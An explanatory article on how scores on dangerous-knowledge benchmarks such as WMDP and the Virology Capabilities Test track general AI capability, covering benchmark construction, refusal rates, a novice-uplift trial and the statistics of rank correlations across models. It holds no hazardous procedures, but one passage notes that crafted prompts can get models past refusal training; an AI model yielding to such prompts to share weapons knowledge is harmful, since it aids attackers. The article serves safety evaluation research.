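# Dangerous-knowledge benchmark scores and general AI capability: how closely they track each other, and what that means

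## What hazard-knowledge tests ask, and what they are compared with

AI language models that do better on ordinary exams in science, mathematics and reasoning also tend to do better on tests of dangerous knowledge, which cover pathogens, toxic chemicals and breaking into computers. The two kinds of test rank models in much the same order.

Both rankings come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks marked in an agreed way. A hazard-knowledge benchmark covers knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer systems. A model's hazard accuracy is the share of those questions it answers correctly, so a higher figure means more hazardous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of safety benchmarks with general ability, and it covered several dozen models.

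### WMDP

The best-known public test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it because governments and AI companies kept their tests of dangerous capabilities private, leaving outside researchers little to work with. Every question has four options and one right answer, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. A model that knows the answers to half the questions and guesses at the rest scores about 62.5%.

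The first version of WMDP had 4,157 questions. The version that Li and colleagues published in conference proceedings has 3,668, as does Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-to-run copy that the UK government hosts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 1,273 questions for biology and 408 for chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for cyber.

| Part | Questions now | Questions in the first version | Topics include |
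|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 1,520 | Past weapons programmes, research on enhanced pathogens, viral vectors |
| Chemistry | 408 | 412 | General properties of the materials, synthesis, procurement, delivery |
| Cyber | 1,987 | 2,225 | Finding weaknesses in code, reading network traffic, using attack tools |

More than half of the questions are about cybersecurity, so an average over all the questions is weighted heavily towards that subject. Coverage within each part is also uneven. In the first version, 1,455 of the 2,225 cyber questions were about finding weaknesses and building exploits for them, and only 21 were about scouting a target. Almost a third of the chemistry questions tested general knowledge.

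The question writers were academics and technical consultants. They began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attack might unfold, and asked what an attacker would need to know at each step. A public list of questions about the most dangerous material would itself help attackers, so Li and colleagues collected closely related knowledge instead. Some questions cover precursors. For example, research that makes known pathogens more transmissible comes before work on new ones. In chemistry, topics such as synthesis range from harmless to sensitive, and the writers looked for material near the boundary of what is sensitive. In cyber, they often tested components. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can cover just one of these.

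At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Two more experts checked the biology and chemistry questions for sensitive information. The team also had the whole set assessed against US export controls before release.

One sample question asks which of four mutations a well-studied virus often acquires when laboratories grow it in cell culture. Someone who has read the right paper knows the answer, and the answer couldn't be used to hurt anyone. As the example shows, and as Li and colleagues concede, a model that has memorised a fact may do as well as one that understands it, because many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data.

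Evaluators collect the answers in more than one way. Li and colleagues show the model the question and compare the probabilities it gives to the four letters as the next piece of text. In symbols, the model's answer to question *x* is

answer = the letter ℓ in {A, B, C, D} for which log p(ℓ | *x*) is highest.

Under this method the model never writes a reply, so it cannot refuse. Inspect Evals has the model write out its choice instead, so a refusal can lower its score. The effect seems to be small, so WMDP scores mostly reflect what a model can recall. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* records refusals from one open model, gpt-oss-120b, on 0.6% of biology questions and 1.7% of chemistry questions, and none from the three other models in the comparison.

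Li and colleagues made one direct check of whether these questions can stand in for more dangerous ones. While writing the biology part, they had set aside 122 questions as too sensitive to publish. They gave these to two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, and each scored about the same on them as on the public questions. They repeated the test after unlearning, a procedure that removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. Accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3% for Zephyr-7B and from 76.3% to 30.9% for Yi-34B, and accuracy on the withheld questions fell with it.

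The fall in scores is more persuasive than the similarity between them, which could be a coincidence, because a change aimed at one body of knowledge also removed the other. Still, the check covers two fairly small models and one field, and the withheld questions came from the same writing process as the public ones. It supports treating WMDP-Bio as a proxy for more sensitive biology questions, but it is much weaker evidence of the ability to carry out a project.

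According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP mostly tests concepts. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that human experts score about 60% on it and acknowledges that a high score doesn't settle whether a model is useful in practice. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) addresses that question. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention organisation, developed it with the Center for AI Safety, a research group that also led the work on WMDP.

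VCT has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each question describes a situation at the lab bench and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts then reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and the team dropped any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web.

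VCT's marking is much harsher than WMDP's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the recommended format, in which each question comes with four to ten statements and a model earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024, so blind guessing succeeds about 6% of the time at best. A score of 50% on VCT is therefore a far stronger result than 50% on WMDP. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialities, and leading models have since passed that by a wide margin. A July 2026 revision cut the test to 279 questions, 107 of which need no image, so scores from different years may rest on different questions.

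VCT excludes general molecular biology and some virology that its makers judged too hazardous. It covers standard laboratory methods, and the same advice would help either a vaccine researcher or an attacker fix a failed experiment. SecureBio states that the test "does not measure hazardousness per se".

### The general side of the comparison

The classic test of broad knowledge is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. Like WMDP, MMLU offers four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

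MMLU and WMDP also share some content, since MMLU includes virology and computer security, so comparing them partly means comparing tests of similar knowledge. But MMLU also covers history, law and philosophy, which have no obvious connection to weapons. Li and colleagues reported both scores for three models, which ranked in the same order on MMLU and on WMDP's biology, chemistry and cyber sections. Zephyr-7B scored 58.5% on MMLU and 65.5% on WMDP biology, Yi-34B scored 72.9% and 76.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 83.4% and 81.6%. Three models are too few to prove much, but larger comparisons look for the same pattern.

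GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a harder exam in biology, physics and chemistry. A typical question, from Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart. Most evaluators use only the 198 hardest questions, called the Diamond set. On these, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists scores of 65% for experts with doctorates, 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, and 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test has become too easy for the best models, and the evaluation company Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases, according to its *GPQA Diamond*.

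No single exam captures general ability, so Ren and colleagues combined MMLU with eleven other benchmarks, among them grade-school arithmetic, competition mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They also used a yardstick that involves no exam at all: training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP. Where a developer has not published the figure, they estimate it as

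training compute ≈ 6 × training tokens × parameters.

Tokens are the words and word-pieces in the training text, and parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. The six is roughly the number of additions and multiplications per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, shows how the calculation works. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 23.8 trillion tokens of initial training and 501.3 billion parameters, of which only 23.4 billion are active for any one token. The calculation should use the active parameters, so the estimate is 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the total would make it about 21 times too high. The estimate also omits later training, which for Beam included four weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on about 10,500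 processors. Compute is a cleaner measure for comparison than an exam because it shares no questions with a hazard test, but the formula misses a growing share of the compute used to train recent models.

Comparisons also need to separate base models from chat models. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A chat model has been trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests. Models gain most of their factual knowledge during pretraining and learn most of their refusals afterwards. Ren and colleagues analysed 27 base models and 26 chat models separately. They report the chat results by default and found that the base model results were generally similar.

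### Knowledge, willingness and harm

A chat model can have knowledge that it declines to share. WMDP and VCT measure the knowledge. Measuring willingness to share it requires separate tests, in which researchers give the model harmful requests and record whether it complies.

Models with similar scores on hazard-knowledge tests can refuse dangerous requests at very different rates. Reflection ran both knowledge and refusal tests on Beam and twelve other open models. GLM-5.2 led on the text-only part of VCT, with Beam 4.4 percentage points behind. The company then gave the models 398 high-risk biological requests from BioTIER, a SecureBio refusal test. Beam refused 64.6% of them, and GLM-5.2 refused no more than 35.9%. Refusing a request also doesn't remove the model's underlying knowledge, and Li and colleagues point out that attackers can often get around refusal training with specially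 crafted prompts.

Besides knowledge, harm requires a person who wants to cause it and can do the physical work. AI Frontiers treats the risk of a biological weapon as a product of how many people have the skills, whether they intend to use them, and how severe the result would be. On that account, models that offer expert virology help to hundreds of millions of people raise the risk by orders of magnitude. Sceptics reply that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck. Li and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks exist but doubt that they will last, given the spread of laboratory automation and outsourcing. They add that some knowledge helps people get past them.

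The argument assumes that access to a knowledgeable model gives a novice the skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In their study, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models of the time with the safety filters off. Four of 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%).

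The models did help a little with some tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, chosen because they did well on biology benchmarks.

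## How the correlation is computed, and what can distort it

To measure how closely a test tracks general ability, Ren and colleagues first reduce each model's results on general benchmarks to a single capabilities score. They then check how well the models' ranking on that score matches their ranking on the test. Other researchers build the capabilities score differently but compare the rankings in much the same way.

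### From a table of scores to a correlation

The calculation starts from a table with one row per model and one column per general benchmark. Ren and colleagues' table for chat models has 26 rows and 12 columns. A five-point gap may be large on one test and trivial on another, so the team standardises each column by subtracting its mean from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. A score of +1 then means one standard deviation above the models' average on that test.

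The next step is principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the rows of a table differ most. It produces one weight for each benchmark, and a model's capabilities score is the weighted sum

capabilities score of model *i* = w₁z*ᵢ*₁ + w₂z*ᵢ*₂ + … + w₁₂z*ᵢ*₁₂,

where z*ᵢ*₁ is the model's standardised score on the first benchmark, and so on. The method picks the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This set of weights is the first principal component. Nobody has to define capability in advance. If the models that do well at arithmetic also do well at common sense and medicine, the sum that spreads them furthest apart is one that rewards doing well at everything.

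An average model scores zero. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56. If the twelve tests were weighted equally, each weight would be 1/√12, or about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. On that scale, Mixtral's score corresponds to being about 1.4 standard deviations above average on every test. The first component captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'. The rest comes from differences in what models are good at and from noise.

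The last step is the Spearman rank correlation. Rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again by hazard accuracy, and write *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks. If there are *n* models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The correlation is +1 when the two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Using ranks ignores the size of the gaps between scores, but it works well for curved relationships. The relationship between two tests is usually curved because scores flatten out near the top and bottom of a test.

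Ren and colleagues score every benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model. If more capable models are more accurate on a hazard test, the test therefore has a negative correlation with capability. Using accuracy itself as the score would make the correlation positive but leave its size unchanged.

The compute correlation is calculated the same way, with training compute in place of the capabilities score. Ren and colleagues had compute figures, either published or estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, for 21 of the 26 chat models. The correlation depends only on the models' order, so an estimate that is 50% too high changes nothing if the next model up used ten times as much compute. But an error of that size can swap two models with similar compute, and counting a model's inactive parameters could move it far up the list.

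Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, they give a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, the two American college admission tests, and an average of 0.675 between pairs of their general benchmarks for chat models. The 0.675 average is slightly too low for a fair comparison with a benchmark's correlation with the composite. The composite combines twelve tests and is less noisy than any one of them, so an ordinary benchmark will usually correlate more strongly with it than with another single benchmark.

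### Item response theory

Principal component analysis needs a complete table of scores. If a model has no score on some benchmark, the researcher has to drop the model, drop the benchmark or fill the gap. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fills the gaps. The procedure puts the average score in each gap, runs the analysis, replaces each filled-in value with the one that the first component implies, and repeats until the values settle. The filled-in values therefore follow the pattern that the analysis is meant to detect, so if the table has many gaps, that pattern can look stronger than it is.

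Most of the possible benchmark scores are missing from public data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered published results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%), even after discarding the models and benchmarks with the fewest results. The gaps aren't random, since popular models on popular benchmarks are over-represented.

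Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with this problem directly. Examiners developed it to compare students who had sat different exams. The research group Epoch AI uses it to build the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a general capability scale that combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core of the model as

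predicted score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α*_b_*[C*_m_* − D*_b_*]) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α*_b_*[C*_m_* − D*_b_*])).

Here C*_m_* is the capability of model *m*, D*_b_* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α*_b_* is the benchmark's slope. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale:

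| Capability of the model | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of nearly equal ability more sharply, but it does so over a narrower range.

The original version of the index used the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores. The sum includes only scores that exist, so nobody has to guess the missing ones. If one model has taken only an easy exam and another only a hard one, they can still be placed on one scale as long as enough other models have taken both, because those models' results show how much harder the second exam is.

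Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a correlation later found between the index and either of them isn't built in.

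The method still depends on the links between tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores possible. If a model has only a few scores and they come from tests that happen to suit it, the index will place it too high.

The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues concede that this isn't strictly true, and other analyses find a second dimension, but the approximation is still fairly good. Its predictions had an average R² (the share of the variation they account for) of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

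The residual is the observed score minus the predicted score. For instance, Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. On a hazard test, a positive residual means a model knows more dangerous material than its general ability suggests. Epoch AI's cyber version of the index applies the same formula to security tests.

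### A wide or a narrow range of models

The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of method. Take eight invented models, ranked 1 to 8 on general capability, with 1 the most capable:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on general capability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank on the hazard test | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

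The squared differences add up to 6. For all eight models,

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (8 × 63) = 0.93,

which looks like near-perfect agreement. For A, B and C alone the squared differences still add up to 6, but now

ρ = 1 − (6 × 6) / (3 × 8) = −0.5.

The two tests' rankings of the three strongest models differ more than they agree. Adding model D raises the correlation to 0.4, and adding E as well raises it to 0.7, even though the rankings of the top three haven't changed. This happens because the denominator in the correlation formula grows roughly as the cube of the number of models, so each added weak model that both tests rank last makes the disagreement at the top count for less.

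Both figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. The 0.93 figure covers a wide range of models, so it is the right one for judging whether hazardous knowledge rises as AI improves from one generation to the next. It would not help a regulator compare three leading models released in the same month.

Real benchmarks show the same effect. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) compared more than 40 benchmarks, using results for over 200 models. For any given number of models, the benchmarks agreed less on models ranked next to each other than on models picked at random. They almost never agreed on the top three. Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for sets of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models, so that readers can see how much it depends on the range of models compared.

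They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the invented example, 26 of the 28 pairs agree, so tau is 0.86, while Spearman's correlation is 0.93. Perlitz and colleagues also found that tau was about 0.2 lower than the ordinary correlation of scores, so a threshold for "high" agreement under one measure can't be applied unchanged to another.

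Noise explains much of the fall in a narrow range. Suppose hazard accuracy equals true capability plus random error, both in the same units. The ordinary correlation between them is then

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²),

where *s* is the spread of capability among the models and *e* is the size of the error. With an error of 5 units, a spread of 20 gives a correlation of 0.97, a spread of 5 gives 0.71 and a spread of 2 gives 0.37. The link between capability and hazard is exactly the same in all three cases.

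Some of that error comes from the number of questions. A score near 70% on the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, and a score near 50% on the 107 text-only questions in the current version of VCT has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The way evaluators run a test adds error too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that different testing software can shift a model's score on the same benchmark by over 5 points. Differences of this size hardly affect a ranking that includes everything from tiny models to the strongest available, but they can easily change the order of the top models.

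### Models released years apart

General benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, even when they test different skills. Epoch AI publishes a matrix of Spearman correlations between 17 benchmarks (its notes also give the number as 15), chosen so that every pair has at least five models in common. The median correlation is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as a maths test and a coding test.

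A correlation of about 0.7 between a biology hazard test and a general exam wouldn't be unusual, because two general exams that look unrelated typically correlate about that strongly. The matrix also includes the ECI's correlation with each benchmark. The median is 0.90, but this is partly automatic because the ECI is calculated from those benchmarks.

Epoch AI warns that release dates affect all these figures. One of its benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would score Claude Opus 4.5 higher than GPT-2 XL, so benchmarks that span many years tend to correlate highly. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so differences between its rankings and those of other benchmarks have a larger effect on the correlation.

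Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, measured how much release dates matter among recent models by applying factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, to the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on that factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this fall of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the true fall could be zero or much larger than the estimate.

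Model size has a similar influence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examined 19 tasks from a public leaderboard of open models. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it dropped to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the part of each score predicted by the number of parameters. So a good part of the correlation came from size, but a moderate correlation remained among models of similar size.

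The usual tool for such adjustments is a partial correlation. If *x* is hazard accuracy, *y* is capability and *z* is release date,

ρ(*x*, *y* with *z* held fixed) = (ρ*_xy_* − ρ*_xz_*ρ*_yz_*) / √((1 − ρ*_xz_*²)(1 − ρ*_yz_*²)).

Suppose hazard accuracy and capability correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.70 with release date. The partial correlation controlling for release date is then 0.31/0.51, or about 0.61.

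Whether to adjust for size and release date depends on the claim being tested. Newer models have more compute, better data and better training methods, and Zhu points out that the part of a score linked to release date contains real progress. If the claim is that hazardous knowledge grows as developers scale up, subtracting size and date removes the effect under study. The adjustment makes more sense for testing the claim that a hazard test merely measures general capability. If that were true, hazard and capability scores should still correlate among models of the same size and age, after accounting for noise.

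A simpler check is to split the sample by date. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and repeated their analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it. Their main findings held in both halves.

### Too few models, and models that are related

A correlation across a handful of models can easily arise by chance. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), a study of 15 models, gives the standard error of a rank correlation as about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. The usual approximation for this error is 1/√(*n* − 1), which gives 0.20 for 26 models and 0.41 for seven. High correlations vary somewhat less from sample to sample, but a correlation of 0.93 across eight independent models would still have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65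 to 0.99.

A July 2026 audit of tests for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) shows how this can affect a conclusion. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests on up to 22 models. One test, AgentHarm, measures whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. In another, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The team used R-Judge to measure specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels as safe.

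Specificity and safety on AgentHarm had a correlation of +0.02 across 18 models, but −0.64 across an initial seven, suggesting a trade-off in which the models least willing to do harm raised the most false alarms. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 18-model result also depended on which developers were included. Leaving out a single developer's models gave correlations ranging from −0.22 to +0.39.

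The correlation between specificity and the general exam MMLU also fell, from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. A researcher who had stopped at nine would have concluded that specificity measured little more than general knowledge. The correlation between MMLU and R-Judge's balanced accuracy, which averages a model's performance on harmless and unsafe records, was more stable. It was 0.71 across the same 20 models and stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever developer's models the team left out.

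These tests measured behaviour and judgement, not hazardous knowledge, so the audit is not direct evidence about WMDP or VCT, but it does show the risk of using small samples. Perlitz and colleagues found the same instability on general benchmarks, where the spread of results across random sets of models approached 0.25 when the sets were small. They recommend using at least ten models, preferably more. Ho and colleagues found that scores on the maths benchmark FrontierMath predicted almost perfectly how long a task AI models could complete (R² = 0.97), better than the full capability scale did (0.85). But they had both measurements for only about ten models, and they warn that very high correlations arise easily from so few.

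The number of models can also overstate the evidence, because developers often release one model in several sizes trained on much the same data. Ren and colleagues' chat models, for example, include both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3. If the developer's training data were rich in virology, both versions would probably do unusually well on a biology hazard test, and the analysis would treat their scores as two independent observations even though both resulted from the same choice of data.

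Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families instead of individual models. Their 53 models belong to 31 families. They draw families at random, some more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the correlation using every model in each family drawn. They repeat this many times, and the spread of the results shows how much the correlation depends on which families are in the sample. The resulting interval is usually wider than one that treats every model as independent.

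Comparing several sizes of one model family isolates the effect of scale better than comparing models from rival companies, because models in a family share data and training methods. But it is a mistake to treat twenty models from four families as though they came from twenty separate developers.

The same problem is worse when one model appears several times with different settings. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep one row per model and one column per family of benchmarks, because near-copies would make scores look more predictable than they are. But duplicates don't always inflate agreement. In Zhu's study of release dates, keeping one row per model raised the main factor's share from 74.5% to 90.2%.

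### Full marks, shared formats and scoring rules

A benchmark is saturated when most strong models score close to the practical maximum, and the order among those models then comes largely from noise. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues that found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be. Desai and colleagues checked for saturation by measuring the gap between the best model's score and the median model's, and dropped four benchmarks on which the gap was too small to mean much.

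Under the logistic formula, scores near either end of the scale carry little information because they change less with capability. If a model's predicted score is *p*, one extra unit of capability raises it by about α*p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25α at a score of 50% but only 0.0475α at 95%, about a fifth as much. At the bottom end, WMDP scores flatten out near the 25% expected from guessing.

Saturation can therefore hide a link between capability and hazard among the best models while the correlation over the full range stays high, much as in the eight-model example. Either test can saturate. A new, difficult hazard test will look unrelated to general ability if the general exam no longer separates the models.

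Two tests may also correlate because they share a format. Desai and colleagues found that subject matter and scoring method both predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlated, and that scoring method was the stronger predictor. The scoring methods were multiple choice, free answers checked against a key, and free answers graded by another AI model. One multiple-choice test of refusals grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the free-answer tests of refusals. Most of the effect of scoring method came from AI grading, and multiple-choice tests did not separate cleanly from free answers with a fixed key. WMDP and MMLU are both four-option tests, so some of their correlation could reflect skill at multiple choice, but the evidence suggests that this is a smaller problem than comparing a fixed-answer test with an AI-graded one.

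Even tests of the same skill can rank models differently if they process answers differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that a single component explained 95% of the variation in a table of scores by task and model. Two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, both ask models to rate the severity of software weaknesses and identify who was behind an attack. Across the same ten models, Kendall's tau between the two benchmarks was 0.29 for severity ratings and 0.24 for identifying attackers, and some models moved by up to five places between the two severity rankings. The benchmarks differ in how they extract answers from a model's text, which alternative names for hacking groups they accept, and how they award marks. Two tests can therefore rank models differently even when a single component explains most of the variation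 in scores.

Within a single test, the scoring formula can affect the correlation just as much. In Wang and colleagues' audit, the official R-Judge score correlated with MMLU at 0.76, while specificity, calculated from the same answers, correlated at 0.16. The official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

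The correlation also depends on which general exam is used for comparison. Perlitz and colleagues found that the benchmark Alpaca v2 had a correlation of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although all three are meant to measure overall quality. Averaging several reference benchmarks made their results about 30% less unstable, which supports Ren and colleagues' decision to combine twelve exams. The reduction was 67% when Perlitz and colleagues also used more models, picked at random, and judged each result against the typical agreement between benchmarks.

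### Correlation and slope

A rank correlation does not measure how far apart the models' scores are. For the eight invented models, the correlation is 0.93 whether hazard accuracy runs from 30% for the weakest to 90% for the strongest or only from 58% to 62%, as long as the order stays the same. The strongest model knows far more dangerous material than the weakest in the first case, and practically the same amount in the second.

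For safety tests in general, Ren and colleagues distinguish how reliably a score rises with capability from how steeply it rises. A developer can pass off a bigger model as a safety improvement only if the safety score rises both reliably and steeply. A hazard test needs the same two measurements. The correlation measures how reliably hazard accuracy rises with capability, and the slope measures how much it rises, for instance in percentage points per tenfold increase in training compute.

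The slope changes along the S-curve, so a model that moves from 50% to 60% on a hazard test may have improved less than one that moves from 90% to 95%. Researchers can convert scores to a capability scale such as the ECI to correct for this, but distances on that scale depend on which benchmarks were used to build it.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much results can depend on which benchmarks are included. The paper builds a capability scale from 4,605 benchmark scores and uses it to estimate how fast the price of AI has fallen for a given level of quality. Six of the benchmarks showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models (the two rankings correlated at 0.998). But under two of the paper's three statistical methods, it cut the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.40 to 0.51 on a logarithmic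 scale, close to the size of the paper's main estimate, 0.51.

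## The 2024 measurement on open models

Among the open models of 2023 and early 2024, hazardous knowledge rose with general capability about as reliably as scores on ordinary exams did. Ren and colleagues measured this on WMDP with 26 chat models and found a capabilities correlation of 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber. These models are now more than two and a half years old and far weaker than the ones people use today.

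### The WMDP results

The chat models came from nine families: Gemma, Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Falcon, Yi, Qwen-1.5, DeepSeek and DBRX. They ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. Most of the 27 base models were the same systems before chat training, but one, Yi-9B, had no chat counterpart in the sample.

Ren and colleagues left out closed models, partly because many of the tests need the probabilities a model assigns to each answer, which are hard to get from a commercial service. They scored OpenAI's GPT-4o separately on ten of the general benchmarks, and it scored clearly higher than every open model. The sample therefore lacked the strongest models of its time. Several members of the team had also helped build WMDP, so the study wasn't an independent check on that test.

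Eight of the twelve benchmarks in the capabilities score are multiple-choice tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU), medicine (MedQA), school science, logic and four kinds of common sense. In the other four benchmarks, the model must produce its own answer. Two are maths tests, one is a mixture of hard reasoning problems, and one requires the model to give the last word of a passage.

In the published tables the WMDP correlations carry a minus sign, because Ren and colleagues inverted WMDP accuracy to make a higher score mean a safer model. Their −0.875 for biology is the same finding as a correlation of 0.875 between capability and hazard accuracy. With the signs turned round, the results are:

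| Part of WMDP | Capability, 26 chat models | Capability, 27 base models | Training compute, chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.925 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.908 | 0.830 |
| Cyber | 0.860 | 0.884 | 0.857 |
| All questions | 0.886 | 0.906 | Not given |

The correlations are easier to picture as differences in rank. A typical one of the 26 chat models moves about four places between the capability ranking and the biology accuracy ranking. The typical move is also about four places for cyber and nearly five for chemistry. If the two rankings were unrelated, it would be between ten and eleven.

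### Compared with ordinary exams

All the WMDP figures are well above 0.675, the average correlation between pairs of general benchmarks. The fairer comparison is with each general benchmark's correlation with the composite, which averages 0.83 among chat models (0.832 for MMLU).

The overall WMDP score correlates with the composite at 0.886. This correlation is higher than those of nine of the composite's twelve benchmarks, including MMLU. Only MedQA and two common-sense tests correlate more strongly. MMLU's correlation is also inflated because its own score is part of the composite. If the twelve benchmarks counted equally and every pair correlated at 0.675, removing MMLU from the composite would lower MMLU's correlation with it to about 0.80.

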